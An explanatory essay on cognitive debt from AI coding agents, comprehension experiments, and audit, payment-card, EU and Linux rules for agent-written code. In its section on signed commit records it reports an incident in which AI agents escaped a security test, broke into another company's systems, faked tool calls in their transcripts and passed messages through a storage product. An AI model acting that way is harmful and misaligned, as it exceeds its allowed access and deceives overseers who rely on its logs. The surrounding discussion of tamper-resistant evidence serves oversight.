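In Naur's examples, the theory of a program was lost when people left, but a team that uses coding agents may never build one. Storey (2026), a software researcher at the University of Victoria in Canada, described a student team that got stuck after seven or eight weeks because every simple change broke something unexpected. The students blamed messy code. When she talked to them, she found nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

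Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, uses the term cognitive debt for the erosion of a team's shared understanding. The analogy is with technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts in the code create later. Gaps in understanding are not new, but in her view they can now grow much faster and are harder to notice. She uses a separate term, intent debt, for goals and reasons that nobody wrote down.

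"Comprehension debt" means much the same. *Comprehension Debt* (Osmani, 2026) defines it as the gap between how much code exists and how much of it any human understands. By that definition, almost every company has always had a large debt, because it runs databases and operating systems that its staff have never studied. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) uses a more practical definition, which compares the understanding a team has with the understanding it needs for present and future work. Under this definition, a team has no debt for a component it never has to change, although it may not know in advance which components those are.

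In the survey by Latif and colleagues, 93.1% of developers agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them in a way they could not explain afterwards. Some professional teams knowingly accept solutions they cannot explain. A developer quoted in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said, "You first let it run, and if it works, you keep moving forward." When a fault appears, some of these teams ask an agent to find and repair it, and rely on regression tests to check the repair.

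In a follow-up post, Storey (2026) accepts in principle the objection that good engineering practice, such as clear specifications and thorough reviews, should prevent the loss. But Storey replies that AI has made code much easier to add, while understanding it takes as much effort as before.

### What the experiments found

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer-science students build a web page for a game like noughts and crosses. Half of them, chosen at random, had an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent group finished faster and met more of the requirements. All the students then answered 12 questions about their own code from memory, apart from any snippets in the questions:

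| Type of question | Agent group correct | Chatbot group correct |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this part for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50% on the second type of question, so students in the agent group barely recognised their own programs. Engineers can look up their code, so it is more worrying that these students often didn't know what a part was for. But the two groups did equally well at predicting the effect of a change, which is closest to what maintenance requires. The researchers suggest that those questions may have been too easy.

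Finally, the students had 20 minutes to extend their own programs, for example with a reset button, and everyone could use only the chatbot. The agent group's advantage largely disappeared. After adjustment for background knowledge, it scored about four percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 16 points lower to 24 points higher. In the researchers' statistical model, the agent group gained about 18 points from starting with better code and lost about 20 from understanding it less well. These two estimates are uncertain because the researchers couldn't randomly assign how well students understood their code.

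The agent group was therefore not clearly worse off, even after losing its agent, and a company that never loses its agent might not notice any harm. The study used students, one small program and a 2025 model, GPT-4.1, and the students extended their code shortly after writing it.

In a randomised trial that Anthropic summarises on its website, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested whether using AI affects learning. They asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to build two features with Trio, a Python library new to them. One group could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. In a quiz straight afterwards, with no AI allowed, that group averaged 50% and the other group averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults. The AI group finished the coding task about two minutes sooner, but that difference could have been chance. Anthropic sells a coding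 agent, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

How people used the assistant seems to matter. Four participants who left everything to it averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65% and were nearly as fast. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the more capable ones may have asked better questions.

In an experiment published in November, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026, *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*) had 35 students, academics and developers each write one short piece of Java by hand and produce another with a language model. The participants then looked for faults the researchers had planted in both. On average, they were 20% faster in the code they had written themselves and found 11% more of the faults. People who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task did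 significantly worse. Oertel and colleagues also cite an experiment with 21 people, by Alakmeh and colleagues, that found no major overall difference in comprehension between working with and without AI.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a much longer period but uses less direct evidence. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025, and looks for signs of AI use in their practice records. Stronger signs went with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those linked to the teams of two elite contests. Among newer users who reached one of those contests, a bigger shift towards AI-like practice went with better results without AI. This may be because some people use AI to practise more effectively and others use it to avoid practising. But the study can't establish cause, and contest puzzles are very different from a company's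 order system. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published "Ironies of Automation", an essay about automated industrial plants and aircraft. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to step in when the machine can't handle a situation. Stepping in takes more skill than routine work because the situation is unusual, but the operators now get less practice. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills they gained by running it manually, which their successors won't have.

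The same could happen to software teams. Suppose a company has 100 faults a year and ten engineers, who each repair ten. If agents take over 95 of the repairs, each engineer will handle one fault every two years, and it will be one the agents could not repair. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, found that people who had asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, although they may have been struggling already.

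Bainbridge's argument assumes that a person is the best backup for the machine. With software, an agent from another supplier may be a better backup than an engineer who is out of practice. People are harder to replace in decisions that depend on the company's priorities. For example, rolling back the rate limiter would help honest customers but let the attacker back in. The person who decides whether to do this needs to know what the limiter protects, but not how each line works.

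### Can you own code you don't understand?

Ewerlöf (2026) argues in *Coding is NOT solved* that "You cannot be responsible for what you don't understand", because an owner has to reason about how the system behaves and repair it when the AI fails. He also sees code as a side effect of clarifying a problem, so people who skip the code may skip the thinking too. He thinks the time spent on understanding code should rise with the risk, and that a prototype or a personal tool can go unread.

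Haldar replies in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming* that nobody has ever understood everything. People need to understand "the right layer, at the right time", in enough detail for the decision in front of them. For the rate limiter, an owner could know its purpose (to stop one customer from overloading the server), its interface (which orders it accepts, and what a refused customer sees) and its limits, including what happens if the database that holds the counts goes down. The limiter might then accept every order or refuse every order, and an owner who hasn't asked which will find out during an outage.

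Haldar's reply works well for simple parts. Willison makes a similar distinction. He isn't concerned about the details of code that fetches data and passes it on, but says that if the core of an application becomes a black box, planning new features gets harder and progress eventually slows. Group B had this difficulty. It knew what the compiler did and had read how it worked, but couldn't tell which additions would fit.

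Engineers can sometimes understand code they didn't write. Latif and colleagues found that developers understood code they had written or code that followed their team's shared conventions, and that seniority made little difference. If every program at a company handles errors the same way, an engineer can predict how an unfamiliar one will behave. The company then has to make sure its agents follow the conventions.

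### How to check an AI's explanation

People still need to understand a program even if an agent can explain it on request, because the explanation can be wrong and someone who can't follow the code may not notice. Storey warns that generated explanations can make a team appear to understand code that it doesn't.

Engineers can test an explanation of what the code does by using it to make predictions. Suppose an agent explains that the limiter allows each account 100 orders a minute, whatever addresses they come from. Then if one account sends 60 orders from each of two addresses in the same minute, the limiter should refuse 20. Anyone can try this on a private copy. The agent could also predict the effect of changing a particular line, and an engineer could then make the change and check. These tests can expose a wrong explanation but can't show that an explanation is complete.

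Running a program can't confirm why its code was written a certain way. If an agent says that the limit on accounts per address was added because of an attack, someone has to check by finding the ticket or asking a person who was there. Without a record, the agent can only guess, and a plausible guess may be worse than "unknown" because the next engineer may rely on it.

### Which remedies have evidence?

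**Decision records** are short notes of what a team decided, why, and which alternatives it rejected. Storey recommends writing them when the decision is made, because the reasons may be impossible to recover later. Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 blog posts, articles and discussions and found that many practitioners recommend such records, but they did not test the proposals. Naur's example shows that documents alone may not be enough. Still, the records take little effort to write, and agents can use them too.

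AI may even encourage people to write more down. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers, some of whom described writing down, for agents to use, knowledge they had previously kept in their heads. But the quality of such notes is doubtful. Latif and colleagues cite a study that found at least one quality problem in more than 99% of 238 instruction files for agents.

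**Writing small critical parts by hand** has some indirect support, because people in two of the experiments understood code better when they had written it themselves. Both tests took place soon after the writing, so the benefit may fade. It also disappears if the author leaves, so it would be sensible for at least two people to know each critical part. In the rate limiter, the critical part might be only the few lines that accept or refuse an order.

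**Repair drills without AI.** Bainbridge suggested that operators should control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. A software team could do the same by repairing planted faults without an agent. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, which did not test drills, participants without AI made more errors, and Anthropic hypothesises that correcting those errors improved their debugging. Drills also cannot cover faults that nobody has imagined, a limit Bainbridge noted for simulators.

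**Walkthroughs.** In a walkthrough, developers take code they didn't write and explain it to their colleagues. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) presents a prototype that links user needs, design decisions, code and tests into a guided route through a program. People choose what goes into the route, and AI helps find outdated parts. The paper demonstrates the prototype but does not measure whether it improves understanding.

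**Tests of staff understanding** have better evidence as a way to measure the problem than as a way to fix it. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students who scored higher on questions about their understanding tended to extend their programs more successfully. A company could ask staff what a part of the code is for or what a change would do, and check their predictions by making the change. A simpler method is to have engineers write down what they expect before each change and count how often they are wrong, since Storey lists unexpected results as a sign of cognitive debt.

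Announcing a test might itself encourage people to learn. Oertel and colleagues cite memory experiments, not involving programming, in which relying on an outside aid did almost no harm if participants knew that a test was coming. Shen and Tamkin's participants also knew they would be quizzed, and the AI group still did worse, but the researchers had encouraged everyone to work as fast as possible, as many companies do.

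## Who answers for unread code, and what must an auditor be able to see?

Even if a company's own staff understand its software, auditors, customers and courts may want evidence of how the company built it and who decided to release it. A coding agent can't pay damages or answer questions a year later, so those duties fall on the company or person who released the code. The Linux kernel project requires a person to review code. The payment-card industry's standard and EU product law don't require anyone to read it, but they make good records valuable.

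### What an auditor examines

A software audit mostly examines how a company controls changes, and auditors rarely read much code. A typical standard for such audits is the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), which covers businesses that handle card data and would apply to the order system if customers paid there by card. The auditor picks recent changes, has to "trace those changes back to related change control documentation", and interviews staff.

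Kainan and Hershman argue that such controls assume a human author "who can be questioned later". Suppose an auditor asks why the rate limiter once counted orders per internet address. An engineer who wrote the code could explain the attack that prompted it. If an agent wrote it, its session has ended, and the commit may carry an engineer's name only because the agent used her account.

Component inventories and provenance records don't fill this gap. Many agents save session transcripts, but Kainan and Hershman found no standard record that connects a session to the commit it produced.

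### A signed record for each commit

They propose a record called agentic process evidence, which works in three steps:

1. Software outside the agent's control logs each session, including the prompts, the tools used, and the agent's replies. It can also record which model the company requested and which one actually answered.
2. When the agent's work becomes a commit, this software writes a statement that names the commit, the task, the person who owns the change and any human reviewer. The statement also contains a cryptographic hash of each session log. The software then signs it.
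3. Before a merge or release, an automatic gate checks the signature and hashes and compares the statement with the company's rules, such as a list of approved models. If the statement is missing, the gate blocks the change.

The last step is easy to get wrong because GitHub counts a required check that reports "skipped" as passed. The gate therefore has to report a failure when it finds no record.

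A signature shows that nobody has altered the statement since the recording software signed it, but not that the statement is true or complete. A session that bypasses the recording software leaves no record. Kainan and Hershman cite an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a security test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An independent review found faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so a log that an agent can write or edit is poor evidence of what the agent did.

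During that incident, the agents exchanged messages through a copy of Artifactory, a storage product from JFrog, where Kainan and Hershman work. Kainan and Hershman's sample records also keep the session logs in Artifactory. A company that adopts the proposal should therefore make sure that its agents can't write to where it keeps the evidence.

The proposal is still untested. Kainan and Hershman describe the components but report no use of them, and their sample records are illustrations. JFrog also has a commercial interest in companies storing such records.

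Still, records that a program can read would solve one real problem with audits. Suppose 2% of a company's changes lack a proper approval, and an auditor checks 25 changes at random. The chance of finding at least one bad change is

1 − 0.98^25 ≈ 40%

so the auditor would more often than not miss the problem. A program could check every change for a missing approval, although it couldn't distinguish a careful approval from a careless one.

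### Can an automated check satisfy the payment-card standard?

Under requirement 6.2.3 of the payment-card standard, a company must have its custom software "reviewed prior to being released into production or to customers". Companies can do this "using either manual or automated processes, or a combination of both", so an AI reviewer or another automatic tool can satisfy the requirement if it checks for known and new kinds of vulnerability and the company fixes what it finds before release.

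Manual review has stricter conditions. The reviewer must know secure coding and must not be the author, and a manager who is neither the author nor the reviewer must approve the result. These conditions don't apply to automated review, so a company that drops human review needs to involve fewer people. The PCI Security Standards Council also notes that code review is tiring and works best in small amounts.

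Requirement 6.5.1 separately calls for "documented change approval by authorized parties", along with the reason for the change, its security impact, test results and a way to return to a secure state. Automation can collect most of this, but the accompanying guidance says that "individuals with the appropriate authority and knowledge to understand the impact" should approve changes. This is only guidance, but a company that let an agent approve its own changes would have a hard time defending the practice. Under requirement 6.5.4, companies must also separate roles so that only reviewed and approved changes go live, partly to make it harder for one person to commit fraud alone.

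The auditor has to be human as well. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025), AI can help analyse data and documents but "cannot assume the role of an assessor". In *AI Principles Securing the Use of AI in Payment Environments*, the council also says a person should be responsible for what AI does in payment systems.

In some other common audits, the company has more say over what the auditor checks. For a SOC 2 report, which many business customers request from software suppliers, the company describes its own controls and an auditor examines whether they work. An automated check can be enough if the company has described it as the control. Honeycomb promised its auditors that humans would review every change, so it would have to revise that promise before relying on an AI reviewer instead. According to Kainan and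 Hershman, ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, also lets each organisation select its operational controls.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products with digital elements sold in the EU. According to Kainan and Hershman's October 2026 summary, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. From 11 December 2027 they must also list their products' components in a machine-readable inventory and deal with vulnerabilities throughout the support period.

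None of these duties requires a person to read the code. A tool can produce the inventory and scan for known flaws, and an agent can write many of the repairs. But a scan alone doesn't satisfy the Act, because the manufacturer still has to deal with what the scan finds and report incidents. The Act doesn't require a log of agent sessions.

The human oversight and logging rules in the EU's separate AI Act cover high-risk AI systems in operation. They don't automatically extend to a coding agent used to write another product. A 2026 amendment set these rules to start in December 2027 for some high-risk systems and in August 2028 for others.

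### What a claimant must prove in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, explicitly counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market "after 8 December 2026", a phrase introduced by a correction published in May. Member states must pass national laws to implement it, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the deadline as 9 December.

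Suppose the company also sells a phone app, and an agent-written update deletes the private photos of a customer, Ana. She has to prove that the app was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Proof that an engineer did or didn't read the code therefore doesn't by itself settle whether the company is liable.

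The Directive covers injury, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of private data. A shop that lost sales because the rate limiter refused its orders would have to rely on its contract or on other national law. The Directive doesn't cover leaks of personal data either, but data-protection law applies to them.

If Ana makes a plausible claim, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it has, such as test results and session logs. The court must presume that the app was defective if the company doesn't comply, or if Ana shows that an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect or its causal role is likely. The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

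A company is probably safer keeping good records, even though it only has to disclose evidence that it has. It might use them to show that Ana's version of the app never sent a command to delete anything, whereas without them it may have nothing to rebut a presumption with. Detailed records can also help the claimant, for example by revealing that the company knew it had skipped a test, but that matters less in a case that doesn't depend on carelessness.

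One defence is that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is objective, so the company's own ignorance doesn't count. This defence will probably get harder to use as AI reviewers improve, because a claimant can run one on the old code and see whether it finds the fault.

The company also can't pass the responsibility to its agent. The Directive treats a business that has a product made and sells it under its own name as the manufacturer. Software developed or supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds a free package into its product is liable if a defect in the package causes damage. People can generally bring claims up to ten years later, so the company should keep the evidence for at least that long. The AI Act's minimum for keeping logs is six months.

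### American law leaves more to the contract

Stanford Law School's analysis of StrongDM argues that US product liability, professional licensing and warranties did not develop with unreviewed software in mind. If an error in agent-written code caused an access-control product to fail, it is unclear whether responsibility would fall on the engineers who designed the process, the company that sold the product or the supplier of the model.

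According to the analysis, suppliers still sell such software "AS IS", under the same disclaimers they used when people wrote and reviewed it. The Product Liability Directive prevents companies from using contract terms to limit their liability to an injured person. In the United States, suppliers can often use such terms to limit their liability to business customers, so a customer buying unread software may need to negotiate better ones.

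Stanford Law School suggested a warranty based on the quality of the tests, but knew of nobody who offered one. Insurers have no category for the risk, and buyers have no standard to compare the software's satisfaction score with. Buyers could still ask what the tests left out, which is more informative than the score.

### Who is responsible for AI-written code in Linux?

Linux developers agreed at a meeting in late 2025 to hold humans accountable for AI-generated code, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Under the resulting rule, in the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, the person who submits the code must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution. They must also add a "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence.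 AI agents must not add this line, because "Only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin". Anyone who submits AI-generated code to Linux without reading it is therefore breaking the rule, but the sign-off can't show whether they read it.

Developers also disagreed about whether to record the use of AI. The rule originally asked for an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and model version. In July 2026, Corbet circulated a proposal by Christian Brauner to replace the name with "LLM", because naming models gave their makers free advertising and added little useful information (Corbet, 2026, *coding-assistants*). At least one maintainer was already deleting the lines, and another developer, Jeff Layton, wanted to drop the requirement altogether. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, objected on the Linux kernel mailing list: "We want to know if a LLM is being used."

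The shorter version was still in the Linux kernel's rules in September, but the requirement was gone by November. Posch (2026) reported the change in October in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*. Maintainers still want to know how a contributor produced a change, but the explanation now belongs in the covering message instead of the permanent change history. LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) complains that nobody will be able to tell easily whether AI introduced a serious defect.

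Brauner's argument is reasonable for deciding whether to accept a change, because the name of the model doesn't affect who is responsible. The argument is weaker after an incident. If a model is found to insert vulnerabilities, a company with Kainan and Hershman's records could list every commit the model worked on, but Linux maintainers would have to search old messages, many of which may not name a model.

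### An audit file for one unread change

The Linux rules also ask AI assistants that fix bugs to report what they could not test, which is good practice for any audit file. The example below covers the repaired rate limiter, which had been refusing honest customers who shared an internet address. All the details are invented.

| Entry | What the file contains |
|---|---|
| Request | Customer complaint, and the earlier ticket about an attacker who opened hundreds of accounts |
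| Specification | Accept at most 100 orders per account per minute. Allow at most five new accounts per address per day |
| Approver | The product manager, who read and approved both rules |
| Security impact | Changes the defence against overload. No new access to customer data |
| Agent and model | Version of the coding agent, model requested, model that answered, and hashes of two session logs |
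| Human reading | Nobody read the code |
| Dependencies | None added. Existing packages pinned |
| Checks run | All existing tests, two new regression tests, a scan for common attacks, a replay of one day's orders, and a review by a second AI model |
| Checks not run | Two servers updating the count at the same moment. Failure of the database that holds the counts |
| Planted faults | Tests caught 18 of 20. Both misses removed the lock that stops two servers from updating the count at once |
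| Permissions | The agent could edit the limiter but not the approved tests, the live system or this file |
| Release decision | The operations manager released it on one server for a day and postponed wider release until someone tests the two gaps |
| Rollback plan | Restore the previous version. A rehearsal took four minutes, and the old version can read the stored data |

An auditor could confirm much of this independently. The commit's hash identifies the exact code, so the auditor can rerun the tests and plant the same faults again. The auditor can also check access settings and system logs to confirm that the agent lacked permission to change the tests. The file would also be good evidence of who approved the rules, who released the change and which risks they knew about. It would cover most of requirement 6.5.1.

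The file would not prove that the limiter is correct or secure. The replay covers only one day's orders, and both AI models may have missed the same flaw. The list of missed planted faults is more useful than the 90% score, because it shows that both misses concern the same untested situation. The file also doesn't show that five new accounts per address is a fair limit, since a university might have hundreds of honest customers behind one address.

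### Is a human signature on unread code empty?

Some people object that a signature means nothing if the signer hasn't read the code. In Kainan and Hershman's example of an agent working alone, the recorded owner is just the person whose account the agent uses, and that person may never have seen the change. A company could also use the signature to blame a junior employee for a fault that the employee could not realistically have found.

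The objection is right if signing means that someone reviewed the code. On an unread contribution to Linux, the sign-off would misrepresent what the contributor had done. But the operations manager in the example can truthfully sign a statement that she read the specification and the test results, and that she limited the release because of two untested risks. She doesn't need to know how each line works to make that decision.

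Managers already sign for code they haven't read. Under the payment-card standard, the manager who approves a manual review can't be the reviewer. The PCI Security Standards Council says this approval makes the review harder to bypass. So a manager's signature can be useful even if the manager isn't an expert on the code, as long as somebody or something has checked it properly.

A signature is worth something only if the signer could have refused to give it. The signer needs the authority to stop a release, enough time to study the file, and enough knowledge to see that a missing test matters. For evidence of this, an auditor can ask how often the signer has delayed or rejected a change. The company could also occasionally submit a file with a deliberate gap, such as a missing rollback plan, and see whether the signer approves it.
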